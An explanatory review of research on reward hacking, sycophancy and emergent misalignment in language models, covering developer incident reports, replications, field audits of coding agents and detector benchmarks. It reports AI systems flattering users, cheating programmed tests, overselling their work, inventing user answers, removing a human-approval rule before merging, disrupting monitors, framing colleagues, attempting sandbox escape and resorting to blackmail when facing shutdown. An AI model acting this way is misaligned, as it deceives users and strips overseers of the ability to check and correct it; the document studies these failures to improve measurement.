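Testing changes one at a time can miss such a problem. Suppose the total reward for a candid answer is 0.4 points higher than for a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.15. Any one change leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.25, so training still favours candour, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05, and training begins to favour flattery.

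Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for deployment tracked sycophancy.
- Its safety evaluations concentrated on direct harm by malicious users.
- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy.

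OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone justified holding back the update, and it chose to launch. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the effect, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judged them by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward signal was also based on the thumbs ratings, so the tests shared its error, and flattery could appear as an improvement. The expert testers were OpenAI's most independent check and the only one that gave a warning.

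The new reward signal was almost certainly a learned approval model, though OpenAI does not call it one. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers that no user has seen, so a signal based on user ratings has to predict how users would rate them. The evidence that this signal caused the sycophancy is weaker than the evidence in the goblin case. Restoring the old version links the sycophancy to the update as a whole, but not to any one change in it. OpenAI writes that each change "may have played a part" and reports no run that left out only the ratings signal. It also published no rate of sycophancy before or after the update.

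Experiments with simulated users, such as those of Williams and colleagues, make the explanation more plausible, because models trained on such ratings learned to encourage users who rewarded encouragement. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also fits the case for later feedback. In it, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

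OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good, and to include sycophancy in its pre-release evaluations. The new evaluations should catch sycophancy if it returns, but they will not catch a fault that nobody has thought to test for, which was the situation in April 2025.

### When preference training cleans up only the chats

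In both of these cases, learned approval appears to have caused the unwanted behaviour. In November 2025, however, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that had learned to cheat programmed graders before it was trained on human preferences.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the design before replicating it. The experimenters first make sure the model knows some ways to cheat on programming tests, either by describing the hacks in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents that mention them, such as invented blog posts and research papers. They then train the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the hacks work. In one hack, the program exits early with a code that signals success. In another, it returns an object that evaluates as equal to anything.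 Finally, the experimenters test the model in situations unrelated to the coding tasks.

The reward in this design comes from running tests, so no learned approval model favoured the hacks. According to Rogero's summary of Anthropic's study, models that learned to cheat also became more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

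Training on chats can produce this split because the approval model scores only the policy's responses to the training prompts. If every prompt is a conversation, the policy never attempts to disable a monitor during training, so the approval model never gives such an attempt a low score, even if it would score one accurately. Good behaviour might generalise from chats to other tasks, but training does not directly reward it there.

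An evaluation that covers only chats has the same gap as preference training that covers only chats. Suppose that a model deceives people in 20% of chats and 20% of coding tasks, and that preference training on chats reduces the first rate to 1% and leaves the second unchanged. An evaluator who reads 500 chats will find about five deceptive answers. A model that had improved everywhere would produce about the same number, so reading more chats would not distinguish the two models. Before the preference training, the same evaluation would have been a fair guide to the coding tasks, because both rates were 20%.

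The goblins spread from one personality to all the others, but Anthropic's correction did not spread from chats to complex tasks. The theory of how rewards change a policy does not predict which behaviour will transfer. Nerdy and ordinary answers are both replies to a user, so they may be more alike than a chat and a long coding task. Neither company tested whether this explains the difference.

Anthropic has acknowledged a similar gap in its own products. *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?* (Palat) reports that most of the company's alignment training for Claude 4 used human feedback on chats, without agentic tool use. Anthropic says this was enough for earlier chat systems but not for more autonomous settings. In one simulated company, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of the relevant scenarios when it faced shutdown. Anthropic attributes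 this to stories about hostile AI in the pretraining text, and says its later training neither reduced nor worsened the behaviour. The case supports the claim that training on approval of chats has limited effect in agentic settings, but it is not evidence that reward hacking caused the blackmail.

### Two replications on open models

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, wanted to know whether Anthropic's result depended on its private models and training methods. They used public models from two series, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most of the reward came from passing tests, and a smaller part came from putting the reasoning in the right format.

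In the prompted version, the instructions described the hacks and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to use them under most strengths of the KL penalty. In the version with synthetic documents, each model trained on about 70,000 documents and received no description of the hacks in its prompt. Both Olmo models learned to cheat from what they had read, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

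The researchers then ran six misalignment tests. The table shows four of them for the runs with some of the highest scores. Two consist of direct questions to the model, and the other two test whether it will disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague.

| Model and source of hack knowledge | Questions, two sets | Disrupts monitor | Frames colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 2.5%, 5.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
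| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 3.5%, 7.5% | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 2.1%, 1.5% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 2.7%, 1.5% | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2%, 3.0% | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3%, 1.0% | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |

In the first row, framing a colleague accounts for more than four-fifths of the average. An evaluator who asked only the direct questions would have put that model's misalignment at about 4%. Golechha and colleagues describe no later preference training that could have made these models' chat answers look more aligned. The rates may be low because the questions are poor tests of small models. When the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the standard way to produce emergent misalignment, its answers to the two sets of questions hardly changed. The replication therefore supports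 testing models in more than one kind of situation, but it does not test Anthropic's finding about human feedback.

The control runs were the main improvement over the developers' accounts. The researchers put each model through the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled, so any remaining difference should come from the hacking. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its control in the version with documents. Olmo 7B had the highest scores, but its control had also become more misaligned, so the evidence that hacking caused its behaviour is weaker than the 65% suggests.

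The results differed from Anthropic's in several ways. Misalignment was inconsistent, even among models that cheated reliably. In a version that combined the documents with the prompt because of a configuration error, GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned than its comparison models. For two of the four models, training on the documents raised the misalignment score before reinforcement learning began, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect. Comparing the final models with the original ones would therefore attribute to hacking a change that came partly from training on the documents.

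Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Golechha and colleagues found that the original judges marked gibberish, confusion and academic discussion from small models as misaligned, so they replaced those judges with a single stricter one, Claude Opus 4.6. A stricter judge lowers the measured rates of misalignment, and no one has applied this one to Anthropic's models.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes another independent replication, with four or five training runs for each setting. Reward hacking increased misalignment with both prompts and documents. Training on the documents alone again raised the initial score, mostly on the monitor-disruption test. Two groups have now found this discrepancy with Anthropic's result.

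The two groups got different results with inoculation prompting, a remedy that Anthropic proposed. During training, developers tell the model that cheating is acceptable, in the hope that it will treat cheating as obedience and not become worse in other ways. This reduced misalignment in *Shallow Beliefs*. In the AISI runs, the models trained with such prompts disrupted monitors and framed colleagues most often, though the researchers describe that result as unclear and obtained it from one model at one strength of the KL penalty.

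### Anthropic's faulty training environments

Anthropic has since published evidence from its own training. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese article on the company's statement of 31 August, reports that Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in the training of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and discarded three days of progress. It also reports that in April Anthropic paused changes to its training environments for about a month to review them, and found that more than 10% had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings.

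Anthropic then trained a model on 80 of these real environments, chosen because models had hacked them or could. In simulations, the model tried to escape from its sandbox, attack internal systems and other organisations' infrastructure, and change its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved comparably.

Comparing a model with its earlier self is better than having no comparison, but it does not separate the effect of hacking from the effect of more training. A second model trained for just as long on sound environments would separate them, as AISI's controls did. The experiment also concentrated the model's exposure to faulty environments, which in ordinary training would have been mixed with many more sound ones. The result therefore shows what heavy exposure can do and is not an estimate of what happened to Claude.

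Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), an essay on what appears to be the same model, adds that the model's bad behaviour depended on the situation. Like the regular Opus, the model, which Anthropic's researchers called Hacker Opus, refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when an ordinary user asked. But it would do such things if the prompt said that it was being graded and the grader was clearly visible.

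As in Anthropic's earlier experiment, the model looked safe in chat but was unsafe elsewhere. The essay attributes the difference to what the model had learned about graded tasks, rather than to preference training that had improved its behavior in chat. Adding agentic tasks to an evaluation may therefore fail to reveal the unsafe behavior if those tasks have no visible grader.

The AISI researchers found the opposite effect in a small test on one misaligned Olmo model. Telling the model that it was being evaluated improved its behavior more than telling it to be aligned did. Models may respond differently to being observed than to being graded on a task, but the AISI effect was small and the researchers are not confident in it.

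### How often it happens in real coding sessions

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) estimates how common such behaviour is in ordinary use of coding agents, which developers' accounts and replications do not show. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, collected about 8,600 real sessions from its own staff and from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and looked for two behaviours. Overselling means describing the work to the user more favourably than the evidence in the session supports. Monitor evasion means weakening a review or test of the work without the user's permission.

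Claude Opus 5, a language model, judged each session against a detailed rubric. It marked a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. In one severe case, an agent removed the rule that required a human to approve its code, merged the code and then restored the rule. In another, a tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty replies, and the agent invented the user's answers and recorded them as decisions.

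| Sessions | Overselling | Severe overselling | Monitor evasion | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 34.7% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

With the same rubric and judge, monitor evasion was about 20 times as common in one set of sessions as in the other. The users, projects and tasks all differed, so neither figure is a rate for coding agents in general. Many sessions require no review, so the agent has none to evade. Including these sessions in the denominator lowers the rate, as does including the gridworld episodes in which the agent failed at the task. One SWE-chat user, whose instructions contained explicit review rules, accounted for 41 severe cases, almost half the total. Without them, the severe rate in SWE-chat would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%.

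The broad rates also include minor lapses. Under the heading "Verified working", one agent wrote that a new link was in a web page's sidebar, although it had no way to see the page. The agent had added the link, but the claim still counts as overselling under the rubric. A session also counts if the agent corrects itself three messages later, because the judge scores each session by its worst point. The severe rates are more informative, but they are probably too low. The judge is instructed to treat a case as not severe when the evidence is unclear, and Transluce found it hard to detect lies by omission, such as calling code ready to merge without mentioning that a required review never ran.

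The checks on the judge mainly caught false alarms. While refining the rubrics, Transluce had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another developer, argue against the severe verdicts. This helps remove false alarms but cannot find cases that the judge overlooked. The agents Transluce names for the SWE-chat sessions are all Claude models, so any blind spot they share with a Claude judge would lower the reported rates.

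Rogero treats these results as evidence that cheating is not limited to tests. They show that agents mislead users when no benchmark is involved, but researchers cannot tell from a transcript which reward taught the agents to do so. We would expect overselling from an agent trained on the approval of a judge who reads the final summary but not the work. It could also come from training on programmed tests, where an agent learns to declare success whatever happened, or from imitating people who do the same. A user's session also contains no reward for the agent to hack, so the behaviour is at most a habit left over from training. Researchers need access to the training process to trace the behaviour to a reward, as OpenAI and Apollo Research had when they tested whether the model o3 favoured its grader over its users.

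### Which cases become public

The developers could report these cases only because someone noticed them. The goblins were discovered because "goblin" is an unusual word and one researcher happened to remember it. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious within two days of its release. If training had made answers slightly more confident than the evidence allowed, no single word would have revealed the change, and it might have looked like an improvement in the A/B tests.

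Developers also decide what to disclose. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws on public documents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The list includes 21 incidents from recent Anthropic system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes detailed reports adds more entries to such a list than one that does not, so these counts cannot be used to compare how often the two companies' models misbehave. METR warns that there may be much worse incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

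A developer can miss cases even when it is looking for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines models that broke into real systems during security evaluations that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later learned that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, and found a fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A simple filter could narrow the search because internet access leaves web and IP addresses in a transcript. Answers written to please a judge leave no such trace, so a developer searching for them would have to decide in advance what counts as pleasing the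 judge.

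## Studies of the instruments that measure reward hacking

A search for reward hacking needs a detector, which may be a word filter, a human reader or a language model with a list of instructions. Two numbers describe its errors. Recall is the share of real hacks that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest runs that it flags by mistake. Together they determine the rate an evaluator observes:

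observed rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose an evaluator checks a medical assistant for reward hacking twice, using a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate. Between the checks, the assistant starts to hack more often and in ways the detector usually misses.

| | Earlier check | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 2% | 4% |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| Real hacks flagged, as a share of all runs | 1.6% | 0.8% |
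| Honest runs flagged, as a share of all runs | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Observed rate | 6.5% | 5.6% |

Training a policy against a detector can lower the detector's recall, so the observed rate of reward hacking can fall even if the true rate doubles. An evaluator who compares rates before and after such training therefore has to measure recall again.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

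true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the earlier check, this gives 1.5/75, or 2%. But when hacks are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 3.5% instead of 5%, the same observations would imply a true rate of 3.9%. An evaluator who found 10 false alarms in 200 honest runs could not distinguish a false-alarm rate of 3.5% from one of 5%, because the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 9%. That interval also includes 6.5%, the observed flag rate, so the true rate could be zero.

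### Published error rates

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors of reward hacking, without training them for this. The models read 5,021 examples from six public datasets, each example a task and a response, and estimated the probability that each response was a hack. An estimate above 50% counted as a flag. Two of the datasets contain long runs in which an agent uses tools over many turns.

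| Detector | Accuracy, all examples | False-alarm rate | Accuracy, long tool-use runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% | 2.2% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% | 3.5% | 80.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.7% | 9.4% | not fully tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 6.4% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.1% | 6.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% | 35.3% | 83.0% |

The researchers aimed for similar numbers of hacks and honest responses, so accuracy looks more reassuring than it would in practice. If only 2% of runs were hacks, Gemini's false alarms would slightly outnumber all the real hacks.

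The four strongest detectors with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the long tool-use runs than on the other examples, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. GPT-5 Nano, the worst detector overall, was the most accurate on these runs. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in many ways besides length, including how people or programs labelled them, so some apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

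Recall can be much lower for hacks that consist of pleasing a person. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives error rates for judges on three tasks with known hacks.

| Task and hack | Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: replacing the function that runs the tests | Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% |
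| Coding: replacing the function that runs the tests | Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% |
| Medical chat: agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis | Qwen3 235B | 14% | 3.2% |
| Biographies: inventing facts | Qwen3 235B | 29% | 25.4% |

The judge was 65% accurate in medical chat, but the table's figures imply that flagging nothing would have scored about 61%. The judge saw the patient's question and the answer but not the physician's reference answer, so it could recognise harmful agreement only if it knew the correct diagnosis. With these error rates, it would report a true rate of 10% as 4.3% and a true rate of 30% as 6.5%. The biography figures come from only 93 examples, but recall was barely higher than the false-alarm rate, so a flag was very weak evidence. Medical chat and biography writing are both the kind of task for which developers rely on learned approval.

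Results for coding also conflict. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built from programming-contest problems, GPT-5 made one false alarm on the unambiguous problems and missed no known hacks. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model that judged agents' transcripts was right only 36.4% of the time, missing 65% of the hacks and flagging 62.5% of the honest runs. Because such a detector is more likely to flag an honest run than a hack, the observed rate of hacking falls as the true rate rises.

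The type of evidence probably explains much of the difference. *EvilGenie* suggests that hacks may be easier to spot in contest problems than in large codebases. The judge in *BenchShield* saw the task, the transcript and the final outcome, but no record of what happened on the host computer or how the reward was produced. For example, a transcript shows that an agent edited a file, but not whether the grader used that file. The sample covered only 26 tasks, so the exact percentages matter less than the missing evidence.

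Judges also misinterpret transcripts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that judges often passed a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result. They also tended to describe programs that did almost nothing as poor engineering, even with a more explicit prompt. The reliance on user acceptance is a serious problem for studies of learned approval, because a policy trained on approval learns to write answers that users accept.

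Including the agent's written reasoning in the transcript affects how well detectors distinguish hacks from honest responses. Quan and colleagues removed this reasoning and measured the change in AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen honest response. AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.849 for a small Qwen model but fell from 0.977 to 0.950 for a larger one.

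Training a detector did not reliably improve its performance on unfamiliar data. The researchers trained the small model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but AUROC on one dataset fell from 0.869 to 0.729. A recall figure therefore applies only to the detector, kind of evidence and kind of hack that were tested.

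### Environments with planted hacks

Evaluators can avoid judging transcripts by planting the hacks themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this with 21 text-based games, including Wordle and Battleship. A program between the agent and the game gives the agent a small file system and checks every action against a list of hacks. The list covers opening a file that contains the solution, exploiting a bug planted in the game's code, reading an opponent's private instructions, and adding text to what the opponent sees.

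Each of 12 models played five runs of three games in every environment. A run counted as a hack if the model hacked in any of its three games.

| Model | Opens solution | Exploits bug | Reads opponent's instructions | Adds text for opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
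| Average of all 12 | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall average hacking rate, 8.5%, but in games with planted bugs it exploited them in 28% of runs, more than three times as often as Gemini. The samples are small. Only five games had planted bugs, so the 28% is seven of 25 runs, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 48%. The differences between kinds of hack are still large enough to show that a model's rate on one kind poorly predicts its rate on another.

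Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 practical command-line tasks for agents. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and logged any access to those files. With the ordinary task instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs and GLM-5.2 in 44.9%.

This kind of detector produces no false alarms about whether the agent opened a file, but it is less clear whether opening the file is a hack. The researchers say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text they print is only a description of what the files are for. On one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests and used them to match the expected behaviour exactly, then told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. A designer might object to the shortcut but would hardly call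 it deception. It can also be unclear whether using a planted bug is a hack. One Tower of Hanoi program lets the player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which a weak player might do by mistake.

The method is also unrealistic, because real systems seldom leave the answers in an open folder. It measures how models respond to this opportunity to cheat, not how often they would encounter one. It also counts only planted hacks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three frontier models, instructed to look for hacks, found exploits in 47 of the 89 environments in an earlier version of the same benchmark. The version with planted files is based on a later release in which 28 tasks had been revised, so it probably contains fewer of those exploits, but an agent that used one would count as honest. Roth and colleagues therefore describe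 their rates as lower bounds on reward hacking.

For learned approval, the more serious limitation is that a model doesn't need to touch a planted file to write an answer that pleases a judge. An experimenter can plant a bias in the judge, as some studies of rubric-based training did, but a person or an automated system still has to recognise the answers that exploit it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

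A model can behave well because its goals match its developer's or because it expects good behaviour to earn reward. Both kinds of model act alike when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so counting hacks cannot distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished them by changing what the model believed the grader rewarded.

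Most of the experiments used harmless choices of coding style. Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension, for example. The procedure has four steps:

- The researchers describe an imaginary world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A language model expands this description into thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos.
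- They train a copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are reversed.
- Both copies solve ordinary coding tasks that mention neither preference.
- The researchers compare how often the two copies write comprehensions. If the copy that believes the grader prefers them writes more, the model is following the grader.

The documents describe what the grader and users prefer but not how AI models behave, so the copies cannot imitate an example. Early experiments changed only the grader's preference, but the models often inferred that other people shared it. Giving the grader and users directly conflicting preferences removed this ambiguity. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a model might recognise the conflict as a test and choose the answer it thought the evaluator wanted.

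To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They then tested a version that another organisation had trained to cheat on programming tests. In comparisons involving the grader, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

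The main results concern four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the models that OpenAI released. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The checkpoints' preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

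The researchers then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and completing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
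| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents said OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. At the early checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader was said to reward completion. At the late checkpoint, they were about 68 times as high. A test in which the model had to decide whether to falsify a regulatory report showed the same pattern.

The 87% figure comes from a copy of o3 with altered beliefs, in a task designed to create a conflict, so it is not the rate at which o3 broke promises in ordinary use. The method measures how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will earn reward, which is evidence of motive. A model trained with a flawless grader could be highly sensitive to the grader and never hack. A model can also hack without this sensitivity. OpenAI's models, for example, may have mentioned goblins out of habit,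 without any belief about what a grader would reward. To predict how often hacking would occur, a developer would also need to know how often the grader's scores conflict with the developer's preferences in real tasks.

A low score on this test is hard to interpret, because the model may not have absorbed the documents or may not have recalled them during the task. Højmark and colleagues found low recall in some of the more complex environments, and they had to revise the documents many times to get reliable results. The evidence of an increase comes from a single training run. But the comparison between early and late checkpoints is more convincing than either score alone, since any bias in the documents should affect both.

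### Counting the same runs in different ways

After detecting a hack, an evaluator still has to decide how to score the run. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

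For example, suppose that in 100 runs on tasks of a certain length, the model succeeds honestly in 45, cheats in 25 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator excludes the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

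Counting cheating runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have succeeded honestly, which may be wrong. Excluding them would overrepresent easier tasks and make the model look more capable, because agents tended to hack more on harder tasks in both studies with planted hacks. Any cheating that the detector missed counts as success under all three rules.

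Measured hacking rates also depend on which runs are counted. In *BAITBENCH*, a Kimi model hacked in 20.8% of all runs but in 46.8% of the runs classed as engaged. For Claude Opus, the two figures were nearly identical, at 76.1% and 76.5%. The gap between the two models was therefore 55.3 percentage points over all runs but 29.7 points over engaged runs.

### Instructions not to cheat

The wording of the task can also change the rate, though studies disagree about how much. METR reported in June 2025 that telling models not to cheat made little difference. In the command-line tasks with planted files, a general warning to avoid unintended solutions reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 34.5% to 15.9% and GLM-5.2's from 44.9% to 25.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8%, but with one run per task, that increase could be due to chance.

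More specific instructions worked better for most models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to 5.7% after a warning about a possible leak of information, and to zero when it was told not to open files containing solutions or tests. Gemini still opened the planted files in 16.3% of runs when explicitly told not to read the folder. In one run with that same instruction, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading the files but perhaps not running them.

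Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a developer who knew about a specific flaw could fix it. The lower rates under specific instructions are therefore weak evidence of how often models would exploit unknown flaws. *BAITBENCH* also found mixed effects from a rule defining a valid solution. GPT-5.4's hacking rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, Claude Opus's fell from 78.9% to 73.3%, and a DeepSeek model's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

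These studies used different models, tasks and instructions, so they do not directly contradict METR's earlier result. But they show that one study's reduction cannot be used to correct another study's rate.

### Whether abler models hack more

Benchmarks give conflicting results on whether more capable models hack more, partly because they define hacking in different ways. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, sets programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. When Roth and colleagues ran it on four strong models, each hacked between 78% and 100% of the tasks. The researchers call this a reflex for capable coding models. Results from four strong models cannot establish that hacking increases with capability, but the benchmark's design favours that trend, because greater programming skill can raise a model's score only by making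 it better at cheating.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite pattern, with weaker models scoring higher for reward hacking. Their 30 tasks ask an agent to build large programs, from a small file parser to an operating system. The agent can run visible tests of individual features, while hidden tests combine the same features. The researchers measure reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the hidden ones.

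The gap between visible and hidden test results does not separate cheating from poor work. Suppose a database program can join two tables and can group results, but crashes when a query does both. It passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one, so the gap grows even if the agent made an honest mistake. One agent in the study wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. Both programs widen the gap, but only the lookup table deliberately exploits the tests. Some of the apparent hacking by weaker models is therefore probably ordinary failure. The same problem affects the finding that the worst gaps grow by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, because larger programs also have more ways to break.

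Games with planted hacks avoid this problem because hacking is measured by counting specific actions, and the measured rates have little relationship with ability. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the average hacking rate and the share of games won without hacking is about 0.3, or about 0.1 when the weakest player is excluded.

The same models can rank differently on different benchmarks. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues compared, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the command-line tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench. On *EvilGenie*, none of the four hacked more than 2% of the time. Task difficulty also complicates comparisons between models, because a task hard enough to lead a weak model to cheat may be easy for a strong one. A fairer comparison would match tasks by how often each model can solve them honestly.

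### What a reported rate should state

Readers need at least five other facts to interpret a reported rate of reward hacking:

- Task success. The report should give separate counts of honest successes, hacks and failures, because an undertrained agent can have a hacking rate of zero.
- Training length. This should include the number of steps and, where possible, results from several checkpoints, since some hacks appear only late in training.
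- The scorer used in training. Readers need to know which model or program supplied the reward, what instructions it had, and what evidence it could see. A judge that never receives a source document cannot reward accurate use of it.
- An independent scorer. It should have no role in training and, ideally, should have evidence that the training scorer lacked. The exploitation rate used in studies of rubrics is one way to report disagreement between the two.
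- Detector error. The report should give recall and the false-alarm rate, measured on runs from the policy being evaluated, along with the number of runs checked.

Recall is the hardest of these to measure when hacks are rare. If 2% of runs are hacks, people who carefully check 500 random runs will find about ten. If the detector flagged eight of them, its estimated recall would be 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 94%. Planting hacks provides many more known cases, but recall on those cases applies to unplanned hacks only if both are equally easy to detect.
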